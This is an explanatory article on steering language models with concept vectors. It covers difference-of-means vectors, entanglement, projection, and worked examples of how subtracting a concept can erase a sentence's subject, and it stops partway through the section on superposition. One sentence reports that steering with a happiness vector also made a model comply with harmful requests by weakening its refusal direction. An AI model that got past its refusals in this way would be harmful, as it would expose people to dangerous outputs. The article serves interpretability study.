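# Entanglement of concepts in neural representations: why subtracting a concept vector can erase the subject of a sentence

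## Concept vectors and what entanglement means

A concept vector is a direction in the internal numbers of a neural network that stands for one idea, such as honesty or weddings. Researchers usually compute it by averaging those numbers over texts that contain the idea and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. They can then use the vector to measure how strongly the idea is present in a new text. They can also change what a language model writes by adding the vector to the model's internal numbers, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs.

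Two concepts are entangled when their vectors overlap, so that moving along one also means moving along the other. Subtracting a concept vector therefore often removes more than the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for fear by averaging over frightened texts, most of which happen to be set in hospitals. The vector will then contain hospitals as well as fear. Subtracting it from a sentence about a frightened surgeon removes the fear, but may also remove part of what made the sentence about a surgeon. Better texts would help in this case. In other cases, the two concepts share a direction inside the network itself, and better texts may not separate them.

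### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers changes this list step by step, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports experiments on Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

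Layers also mix in information from the surrounding tokens. The word "bank" starts as the same list of numbers in every sentence, but after a few layers its activation in a sentence about a river differs from its activation in a sentence about a loan. By the middle layers, one token's activation can hold some information about who the sentence is about, its mood and its language in the same 4,096 numbers.

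The layers communicate through a running total, which at any depth is the sum of the token's starting list and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A researcher who adds a vector from outside therefore changes the stream in the same way a layer does, and all later layers work from the altered total. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 4,096 numbers therefore need not mean anything individually, which is a reason to look for meaning in directions.

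### The difference of means

The standard recipe needs a set P of texts with the concept and a set N of texts without it, called the contrast set. The researcher runs the model on all of them and records one activation h(x) per text at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over many tokens. The concept vector is

v = (1/|P|) Σ h(x) over P − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over N

where |P| and |N| are the numbers of texts. Whatever the two sets have in common appears in both averages and cancels. Whatever differs between them stays in v, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) puts the condition plainly: the difference isolates a concept if the two sets differ in that concept alone, and in practice they often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as well.

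The vector therefore depends heavily on the contrast set, and practice varies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the vector for a word is the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" plus that word, minus the average over 100 unrelated common nouns. This subtraction removes the form of the request but leaves everything that distinguishes the word from an average noun. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) use tighter controls in *From Stories to Features*. For each of 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, they had a language model write 1,000 stories per side, with each matched pair of stories starting from the same setup. They conclude that a concept alone does not determine a direction, because its vector changes with the opposite chosen. For example, subtracting deception from honesty would give a different vector than subtracting tactful silence.

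Computing the difference of means requires no training. A linear score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The research group EleutherAI proved that adding the difference of means raises every linear score that predicts the labels "with the concept" and "without it" better than a fixed guess could. The vector therefore pushes in the right direction even when some labels are wrong, or when the network relies on a slightly different concept from the one the researcher had in mind.

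The same theorem shows why subtraction is risky. In the hospital example, most of the fearful texts are about hospitals, so a linear score for "this text is about a hospital" would predict the fear label better than a fixed guess. Subtracting the fear vector must therefore lower the hospital score. The property that makes the method robust to sloppy labels also makes it shift whatever correlated with the concept in the collection.

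### Reading, subtracting and projecting out

Researchers read, or probe, an activation h for a concept by taking its dot product with the concept vector v. They multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A high value of h·v means that the activation points the way v does. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, h·v / (|h||v|), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare two concept vectors.

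Constant subtraction replaces h by h − αv, where α is a strength that the researcher sets. Steering is the general name for adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector in this way. Projecting out replaces h by

h − (h·v / |v|²) v

which removes exactly the part of h that lies along v and leaves a dot product of zero.

If an activation has only two numbers, h = (6, 2), and the concept vector is v = (2, 0), constant subtraction with α = 1 gives (4, 2), so some of the concept remains. With α = 5 it gives (−4, 2), which overshoots and represents the reverse of the concept. Projecting out v gives (0, 2). For a token with no trace of the concept, h = (0, 2), projecting out v changes nothing, but constant subtraction with α = 1 gives (−2, 2), because it subtracts the same vector from every token whether or not the concept is present.

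In their steering tests, Scherbakov and colleagues added sizeable vectors, between a tenth and a half as long as a typical activation. When they subtracted a vector for "intellectual honesty about limits" at the highest strength, Qwen3-8B still talked about its abilities, boasting of its "exceptional intellect" and its prizes. The vector was honesty minus overclaiming, so subtracting it meant adding overclaiming and subtracting honesty.

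Projecting out v avoids that reversal. The averages of P and N differ by exactly v, so removing everything along v makes them coincide, and no linear score can then tell the sets apart better than a fixed guess. EleutherAI's researchers showed that neutralising this direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase the linearly available information about a yes-or-no concept. But the projection also removes any part of the representation of hospitals that lies along v.

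Researchers also use projection to clean the vectors themselves. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computes a vector for each of 171 emotions by averaging over stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all the emotions. It then finds the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half the variance, and projects them out of every emotion vector. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) cautions that this may also discard information relevant to sentiment.

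Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of overlap between concepts because part of it can come from how the vectors are computed. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* contrasts each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven, so the eight resulting vectors add up to zero. The dot products of any one vector with the other seven must therefore sum to minus its own squared length. This means the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the method produces some negative overlap regardless of how the model represents emotions.

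The angles between concept vectors also depend on a choice of geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that one can stretch the space in which a model represents its output words, and make a compensating change to the vectors for the text so far, without changing any next-word probability. The stretching does change the cosines between concepts, so training does not determine one correct set of angles.

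A vector can detect a concept well even when its direction depends heavily on which stories were used to compute it. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from only eight stories per side and tested them on new stories. A typical vector ranked a story with the concept above a story with its opposite 81 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Yet two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate batches of eight, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Subtracting a vector computed from few stories therefore also removes a large component that came from the choice of stories.

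### From word arithmetic to steering

Arithmetic on meanings became well known through word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?" they computed b − a + c and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as see : saw = return : ?, their best vectors were right almost 40 per cent of the time, far above chance and better than earlier methods. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, applied the same arithmetic inside a modern language model.

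Word vectors also gave an early example of entanglement. Braun recalls that "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "homemaker". The arithmetic was meant to change only the gender, but it changed the job too.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied concept vectors to image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on photographs of striped things from its activations on random photographs, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the "concept activation vector" for stripes. They used this vector to measure how much the network's classification of an image as "zebra" depended on stripes. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, were often far from perpendicular, which they considered natural. When they used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of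 stripes, the top three were pinstripes, because the vector had also captured the suits that CEOs wear.

In language models, the step from measuring to intervening is associated with *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model continued a new prompt. The prompt "I hate you because" normally led to an insult, but with the vector added, the continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions with wedding words from about 2 per cent to more than 90. Since the same operation can change both tone, as with love and hate,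 and topic, as with weddings, a subtraction aimed at tone could plausibly also shift what the text is about.

All this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent human-understandable concepts as directions in activation space. In the weak version this is approximately true for some concepts, and in the strong version it is true for nearly all. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for today's language models.

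Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the linear representation hypothesis: pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, differ by parallel vectors; a linear score can measure a concept; and adding a vector can change one concept without changing others. The third meaning assumes that the concepts are not entangled, so they apply it only to concepts that can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They also explain how a measured vector can fail to isolate one concept. If French text were disproportionately about men, a classifier trained to detect French could learn to use maleness as evidence of French.

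### Polysemy, polysemanticity and entanglement

Entanglement is easy to confuse with polysemy and polysemanticity. Polysemy is a property of words such as "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money. Polysemanticity is a property of a neuron or direction that responds to several unrelated things. The textbook example is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) name superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as a primary cause.

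*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses words with several meanings to test sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to break polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But polysemous words and polysemantic neurons are separate phenomena, since a network can keep a word's two meanings well apart, and a neuron can respond to two things that no single word covers.

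Entanglement is a relation between two concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a case in which steering a model with a happiness vector also made it comply with harmful requests. The direction for happiness overlapped with whatever governs refusal. The word "happiness" does not also mean obedience, and the finding does not depend on what any single neuron responds to. A change like this, in a concept that was not the target, is called spillover.

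Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give entanglement a formal definition. They start from a vector v₁ whose dot product is higher for activations that contain concept 1 than for activations that do not. The vector is entangled with concept 2 if

a⁺·v₁ > a⁻·v₁

for every activation a⁺ from the examples with concept 2 and every activation a⁻ from the examples without it. In their illustration, a vector with the label "striped" may encode red as well, so that red images score higher on it than images that are not red. Anyone who uses it to ask how much a network depends on stripes will then get an answer about stripes and redness together.

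The definition is strict if read literally, because a single exception among the examples breaks it. Nicolson and colleagues note that in practice the classifiers behind such vectors are right only 80 to 95 per cent of the time, so even a vector's fit to its own concept is approximate. Averaging both sides of the inequality over all the examples gives v₁·v₂ > 0, where v₂ is the difference of means for concept 2. Any pair that meets the definition therefore has a positive cosine similarity, but a pair with a positive cosine can still fail the definition, because the averages can be in the right order while many individual examples are not.

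Braun uses a looser criterion, calling two concepts entangled whenever their directions are not perpendicular. Under this definition, entanglement can vary in degree and includes negative overlap, where subtracting one concept adds some of the other. This definition is more useful for determining what a subtraction removes.

Braun also doubts that all entanglement is an error. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a toxicity vector with no overlap with negativity might no longer represent toxicity.

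## How subtraction removes the subject: the arithmetic

A made-up example shows how subtracting a property can also remove the thing that has it. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, which measure how royal its content is, how much it concerns a person, and how female it is, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present).

A researcher wants a vector for royalty. Texts about monarchs average (1, 1, 0.5), because all of them concern royalty, all concern people, and half of those people are women. For the contrast set, the researcher takes a mixed collection of recipes, weather reports and news. Only a fifth of these texts concern people, again half of them women, so the collection averages (0, 0.2, 0.1). The difference of means is

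v = (1, 1, 0.5) − (0, 0.2, 0.1) = (1, 0.8, 0.4)

Suppose a sentence about a queen has the activation (1, 1, 1). Constant subtraction with α = 1 leaves (0, 0.2, 0.6), so it removes the royalty, as intended, but also most of the person. Projecting out v does no better. The dot product of the queen's activation with v is 2.2 and the squared length of v is 1.8, so the projection removes 2.2/1.8, or about 1.22, copies of v and leaves (−0.22, 0.02, 0.51). About half of the femaleness remains, but almost none of the person.

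If the contrast set is non-royal people, whose average is (0, 1, 0.5), the concept vector is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting it from the queen's vector leaves (0, 1, 1), which represents a woman.

| Activation | Contrast set | Constant subtraction, α = 1 | Projecting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen (1, 1, 1) | mixed texts | (0, 0.2, 0.6) | (−0.22, 0.02, 0.51) |
| queen (1, 1, 1) | non-royal people | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
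| woman (0, 1, 1) | mixed texts | (−1, 0.2, 0.6) | (−0.67, 0.47, 0.73) |
| woman (0, 1, 1) | non-royal people | (−1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The woman's representation has no royalty component, but removing the vector derived from the mixed texts still distorts it. Its dot product with that vector is 1.2 because the vector also has a person component. Projection removes about half of the woman's person component and makes her royalty component negative, while constant subtraction removes four fifths of her person component.

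The well-known word arithmetic avoids this problem because it adds a word as well as subtracting one. On the same axes, "king" minus "man" is (1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0), which is royalty without a person. Adding "woman", (0, 1, 1), puts the person back and gives (1, 1, 1). Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested about 30,000 such combinations in four language models. They used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, to describe each combined vector. At the position of the word itself, the descriptions included the expected answer 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. So the rest of the meaning can survive a subtraction when a closely matched addition restores what the two words shared, which subtraction alone does not do.

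### When the contrast set differs in more than the concept

In the queen example, the problem comes from the choice of texts. The person component of v is the average value for "person" in the monarch texts minus the average in the contrast texts, or 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Constant subtraction removes α times this difference from every activation. If half of the contrast texts were about people, the difference would fall to 0.5. If people were more common in the contrast texts than in the positive texts, the difference would be negative, and subtracting v would increase the person component.

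Matching the contrast set on one property does not match it on the others. For example, a contrast set of ordinary men averages (0, 1, 0) and gives the concept vector (1, 0, 0.5). Subtracting that vector from the queen leaves (0, 1, 0.5), which keeps the person component but halves the gender component.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes using the full dataset as the contrast set as a common shortcut when matched examples are unavailable. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) informally demonstrates how the choice of contrast affects a vector in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, by listing the words the vector most strongly promotes. The average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all promoted nearly the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous",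 because a large component common to all text dominated them. After subtracting that component, the sports vector promoted "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit dramatic stories in general. Using the same sports stories but subtracting the average of stories from several genres instead gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

A controlled experiment supports the same point. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for ten concepts from two equal-sized collections of examples. One collection kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed collection, the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72 per cent of the vector's squared length lay along the topic. The steering score,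 which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction-following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. When they deleted the topic direction from the vector, the score returned to 0.583. Because they varied the skew and deleting the topic direction undid the harm, this is good evidence that the choice of texts contaminated the vectors. However, they were adding concepts and did not measure whether subtracting one removes a subject.

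The contaminating property can also be as superficial as an answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that must recognise when one statement contradicts another. On these items, the models almost always answered "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. The difference between successes and failures therefore mainly captures a preference for one label, though a researcher might mistake it for a vector of sound reasoning.

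If this is the cause, a matched contrast set, in which paired prompts differ only in whether they include the concept, should prevent the loss. *CASteer* (2025) builds its vectors from such pairs for image models. Removing the unwanted properties from the vector afterwards should also work, if the researcher knows which ones to remove. Setting the person and female components of (1, 0.8, 0.4) to zero gives (1, 0, 0), the same vector as the matched contrast.

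However, tight matching narrows the range of contexts in which a vector works. *AutoLexSteer* computed several vectors towards the word "bank", each starting from a different neighbour such as "treasury" or "lender". The cosine similarities between these vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4. The vector from "treasury" reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but when the model would otherwise have written "lender", it shifted the output to another neighbouring word.

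### When the model's own directions overlap

Even a perfect contrast set does not help if the model represents two concepts along non-perpendicular directions. A two-dimensional example shows this. Let the direction for royalty be r = (1, 0) and the direction for person be p = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. A commoner is p, and a monarch is r + p = (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting the average commoner from the average monarch gives exactly r, so the vector contains only royalty.

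Suppose that later layers measure how much of a person is present by taking the dot product with p. The commoner scores 1. Constant subtraction with α = 1 turns the monarch into (0.6, 0.8), which is the same vector as the commoner, so it also scores 1. Projecting out r instead leaves (0, 0.8), which scores only 0.64, because projection removes everything along r, including the part that belonged to the person.

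If the cosine similarity is c, projecting out r leaves a person score of 1 − c². Constant subtraction damages the person score when it removes more royalty than is there. Subtracting r from the commoner, who has no royalty, leaves (−0.4, 0.8), with a person score of 0.4, or 1 − c in general. Subtracting 2r from the monarch (α = 2) gives the same result.

With a skewed contrast set, constant subtraction damages the representation of the queen even at the correct strength. With a clean vector and overlapping directions, it does so only when the researcher subtracts too much. Better contrast texts should reduce the damage from a skewed set but not the damage from subtracting too much. If directions overlap, the damage to a neighbouring concept should also grow with its cosine similarity to the vector, a prediction that several steering experiments have examined. The damage should grow slowly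 for projection and faster for misplaced constant subtraction. At a cosine of 0.1, projection removes 1 per cent of the person score and misplaced subtraction removes 10 per cent.

The remedy must then change the direction of the subtraction. Removing from r its component along p gives r − 0.6p = (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to p, so subtracting it at any strength leaves the person score unchanged. Each unit of strength lowers the royalty score by only 0.64, so the researcher must subtract about 1.56 times as much of this vector as of r to get the same reduction. This factor grows as the two concepts' directions get closer, and if the directions are identical, the concepts cannot be separated.

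Whether projecting out r does harm depends on how later layers measure the person. If they used only the second number in the list, which the projection leaves unchanged, there would be no harm. The cosine between two concept vectors is therefore a reason to expect damage, but confirming it requires checking the model's output.

### When one vector averages several senses

A vector for a word can cause a third kind of loss, because it averages over the word's meanings. The activation for a word also holds information about the word itself. As Feucht and colleagues point out, a model may need to represent that a boat floats and carries people, but also that "boat" starts with "b" and rhymes with "goat". Take three axes for finance, river and word form. A financial bank is (1, 0, 1) and a river bank is (0, 1, 1). If four in five uses of "bank" are financial, the average over all uses is

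0.8 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.8, 0.2, 1)

Subtracting this "bank" vector from the river bank activation leaves (−0.8, 0.8, 0). Most of the river component remains, but the word component is gone and the finance component is now negative, even though there was no mention of finance in the sentence. Projecting the vector out changes the activation less, leaving about (−0.57, 0.86, 0.29). For the financial bank, constant subtraction leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0), which is almost nothing.

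The damage depends on how often each sense occurs in the averaged texts and on which sense the edited sentence uses. Overlapping directions do not contribute, because the three axes are perpendicular here. The damage should be greatest for vectors from the model's input, before context has separated the senses, and smaller for vectors from middle layers.

Restricting the average to financial uses only partly solves the problem. It gives (1, 0, 1), and subtracting that from the river bank vector leaves (−1, 1, 0), which still lacks the word component. To isolate finance, the researcher also has to cancel the word form, for example by averaging over many financial words and subtracting the average over many other words. If that yields (1, 0, 0), projecting it out leaves the river bank vector unchanged.

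*AutoLexSteer* reports a case where steering produced the wrong sense of a word. Given "The government moved public reserves to the", Llama-3.1-8B normally continued with "treasury for safekeeping". When the researchers added a vector computed by subtracting the input embedding for "treasury" from the one for "bank", the model continued with "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". When they instead used a middle-layer vector computed from lists of clues that pointed to one word or the other, it continued with "bank for safekeeping".

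Across 15 target words, the vectors from the input also averaged a lower score for steering towards the target, 0.43 out of 2 against 1.28 for the middle-layer vectors. On unrelated prompts, they raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, by an average of 1.42, against 0.08. These averages are weak evidence about word senses, because the researchers chose the target words for having one dominant meaning. The input vectors may have failed because the researchers injected them at a layer where the model encodes information differently. The river bank is a single published example that fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

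### Why strength and position matter

Subtracting α copies of the vector from the mixed texts turns the queen into

(1 − α, 1 − 0.8α, 1 − 0.4α)

Her royalty component reaches zero at α = 1 and her person component at α = 1.25. At α = 2 her activation is (−1, −0.6, 0.2), which points away from persons. With the matched vector it is (1 − α, 1, 1), so increasing α further pushes royalty below zero but leaves the person component unchanged. Researchers usually choose α by looking at its effect on the text. If traces of the concept remain, they increase α, which also removes more of whatever else the vector contains.

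Values below zero also affect a model's output. Subtracting a concept lowers the scores of tokens that fit it and raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that these opposing tokens can dominate the text even though they are unrelated to the prompt. The model it describes therefore gates the subtraction to avoid promoting them.

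*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) generalizes projection to h − β(h·s)s, where h is the activation, s is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and β sets the strength. Setting β = 1 projects the concept out, and β = 2 reflects the activation, replacing the concept with its opposite. For the queen and the vector from the mixed texts, β = 2 gives about (−1.44, −0.96, 0.02).

A test on Llama-2-7B-chat used this operation to replace toxicity with helpfulness and measured how well the model could still write about four other topics, including sarcasm and mathematics. The score was 8.46 out of 10 without steering, 8.45 at a steering strength of β = 3, and 3.11 at β = 5. The arithmetic on a single activation predicts a steady loss. The sudden drop suggests that the rest of the network can compensate for an error only up to some point, so steering that is harmless at one strength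 may do damage at a higher one.

The choice of tokens matters because constant subtraction removes the same amount from each one. According to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), researchers usually apply the vector at every token of the input. In "The queen handed the woman a letter", the token "letter" might be (0, 0, 0) on the three axes. Constant subtraction turns it into (−1, −0.8, −0.4), which gives the token a strong signal about royalty and people that it didn't have before.

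One precaution is to subtract v only at tokens whose dot product with v is positive. This leaves "letter" unchanged, but the dot product of "woman" with the vector from the mixed texts is 1.2, so the subtraction still removes four fifths of its person component. With the matched vector, the dot product is 0 and "woman" is unchanged. Choosing the right tokens therefore depends on having a vector that isn't mixed with other concepts.

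Subtracting only at the word "queen" has a different weakness. By a middle layer, the tokens after "queen" may already carry some of the information about her, so both the royalty and the person may remain available elsewhere in the sentence.

A vector's effect also depends on which tokens it comes from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes vectors averaged over prompts and answers and removes the component associated with the moment the model starts its task. Removing it lowered steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. A vector that seems to describe the target can therefore get some of its effect from a different component, and cleaning the vector may remove that component too.

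Gaintseva and colleagues also tested a prompt that lacked the unwanted concept. They steered Qwen2.5-14B with a vector meant to turn horses into motorcycles, then asked for a short story about a motorcycle. The ordinary method produced a story about "an old stallion named Max". The reflection works in both directions, so it also turned the motorcycle, which the researchers wanted to keep, into a horse.

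### How close the experiments come

No published experiment appears to show a language model losing the subject of a sentence because a researcher subtracted one of the subject's properties. In the motorcycle story, the vector represented the subjects themselves rather than one of their properties. The effect in the queen example is a deduction from the arithmetic, and experiments support the individual steps.

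The nearest case comes from text autoencoders, an older kind of system that compresses a whole sentence into one vector and then rebuilds the sentence from it. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) trained such networks and computed a sentiment vector as the difference between the mean vectors of positive and negative restaurant reviews. They then subtracted multiples of it from the vector for "i really love the authentic food and will come back again". When they subtracted 1.5 times the sentiment vector, the rebuilt sentence was about not liking the food. When they subtracted twice the vector, the result was a complaint about "pretentious service" that no longer mentioned the food.

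Across the test set, doubling the strength raised the share of sentences with the intended sentiment from 36 to 92 per cent. Word overlap with the original sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 40.9 to 7.3. Part of that fall was necessary, since a negative review needs different words from a positive one. Another printed example kept its subject at full strength, when a complaint about tasteless, slimy food became "the food is gigantic". The experiment shows that subtraction can remove a subject in this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

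Other sentence autoencoders show that averages and differences carry subjects. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) describes changing a sentence's subject by subtracting the average vector of sentences with that subject and adding the average for the desired one. A researcher who subtracts a concept vector built from positive texts that happen to share a subject does the first step by accident. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) compares adding and subtracting the vectors of two sentences with similar content. The sums tended to keep what the sentences had in common, such as a reference to animals. Subtracting the vectors of two sentences about water produced a sentence about quartz, as expected from the algebra, because the shared part cancels.

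Evidence from current language models gives less support to a simple reading of the arithmetic. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied mathematical concepts in which one includes another, as "rectangle" includes "square". He subtracted the vector for the broader concept while a model wrote about the narrower one. If the arithmetic applied directly to the text, this should remove much of its subject. In the smaller of two models, the name of the broader concept fell from 0.51 to 0.33 occurrences per 100 words at the highest usable strength. Another model, used as a judge, rated the text as shifted slightly away from the concept, with a score of −0.18 compared with −0.11 for random vectors. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent.

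Gangloff also compared steering with a simple edit. Inserting one sentence about the broader concept into a finished text moved the measured level of that concept by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected the change. Adding the concept vector during writing moved the level more, by 0.21, but the judge detected almost no difference. One likely reason is that the direction that best detects a mathematical concept is nearly perpendicular to the direction that most makes the model write its name. A dot product can therefore change considerably while the text barely changes. In the queen example, a person score of 0.2 does not by itself mean the model will stop writing about a person.

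The description tool that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used could test this more directly. A researcher could compute one royalty vector with mixed texts as the contrast set and another with texts about non-royal people, subtract each separately from the activation for "queen", and check whether the tool's descriptions still mention a woman. The researcher could then have the model continue the sentence after each subtraction to see whether any loss also appears in the generated text.

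## Why related concepts share directions: theory and toy models

When a network stores two concepts in overlapping directions, removing one can disturb the other, however carefully the researcher chose the texts. Training could produce this overlap for two reasons. First, a network represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it cannot give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. This alone would make even unrelated concepts overlap slightly. Second, related concepts often appear in the same texts, so a network can save space by representing them partly together. Surgeons would then overlap with hospitals and queens with people, and this kind of overlap could remove the subject of a sentence.

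### Words that share contexts

The oldest of these accounts concerns word vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains when the word has several meanings. Their example is "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They concluded that

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃)

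where the vectors on the right are the ones that the three senses would have if each were a separate word. The weights come from how often each sense occurs. For a word with two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times,

α₁ = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and α₂ = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)

This is the same weighting as in the "bank" example, where it came from an average computed by hand. The theorem shows that training can also produce this average.

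The proof assumes that every short window of text has a topic vector c, and that the probability of a word w appearing in the window is proportional to exp(c·v(w)), where v(w) is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point the same way as the topic are therefore more likely. It also assumes that, given the topic, the words in a window are independent of each other. Arora and colleagues derived from this that a word's vector can be found by averaging the word vectors in each window that contains the word, averaging the results over all such windows, and multiplying by a matrix A that is the same for every word. If 80 per cent of the windows around "bank" are financial, they get 80 per cent of the weight in the average, and multiplying by A preserves that weighting. The result holds as the collection of texts grows without limit, with the vectors of all other words held fixed.

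To test the weights, Arora and colleagues picked pairs of words at random and replaced every occurrence of either word in Wikipedia with a single invented word. They then trained a vector for the invented word and compared it with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. With 1,000 such pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for GloVe, a standard way of computing word vectors. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was 0.77. Their own training method gave 0.72 and 0.75 for the same two tests. Two random vectors of 300 numbers would have a cosine similarity near zero, so all four results are close matches.

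The senses of a real word are less distinct from each other than two random words are, and the evidence for them is weaker. Arora and colleagues computed a vector for each sense of a real word from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The word's own vector had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 with the nearest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The test allowed any weights, so it supports a weighted sum but not the claim that frequency determines the weights.

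The dependence on context also explains why different words share directions. Words that appear in similar windows have similar average contexts, and therefore similar vectors. Suppose the average context of "surgeon" is 0.7m + 0.3s and that of "hospital" is 0.7m + 0.3p, where m is a medical direction, s and p are specific to the two words, and all three are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. If the matrix A leaves these directions unchanged, the two word vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. Projecting out "hospital" would then leave about 29 per cent of the score for "surgeon".

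Arora and colleagues looked for these shared parts by finding about 2,000 directions from which any word's vector can be approximated as a sum of at most five. For "tie", one of the five directions lies near "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another near "wires" and "cables". The clothing direction therefore connects one sense of "tie" with other clothes. Another of the five, near "soprano" and "baritone", appears to be a mistake.

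Language models don't keep one fixed vector per word beyond their first layer, so the theorem does not apply directly to activations in the middle layers. However, a similar argument applies to their output. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token, and it has many more tokens than dimensions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the best arrangement is then to build each token's vector from a smaller set of shared directions:

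w(t) = Σ α(t,f) d(f)

where the sum runs over the attributes f of token t, and d(f) is the direction for attribute f. They assume that tokens share attributes and that only a few attributes are present in any one context. The shortage of dimensions alone would only force some vectors to overlap. The assumption about attributes is what makes the related ones overlap.

To find a direction for France, Saurez and colleagues take the model's internal representation of the word "France" and subtract the average representation of all the country names in their test, because each of those representations also includes the concept of being a country. Without that step, subtracting the France vector from the representation of a sentence about Paris would remove some of the general concept of a country along with what is specific to France.

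### Superposition of independent features

The 2,000 directions that Arora and colleagues found fit into a space of only 300 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. In 2022, a team mostly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built very small networks to study when training produces such crowding. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave each network a list x of n features, meaning properties of an imaginary input. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

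h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is Wᵢ, the direction for feature i. The bias b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

Two effects compete during training. For a simpler version without the ReLU, the error is roughly

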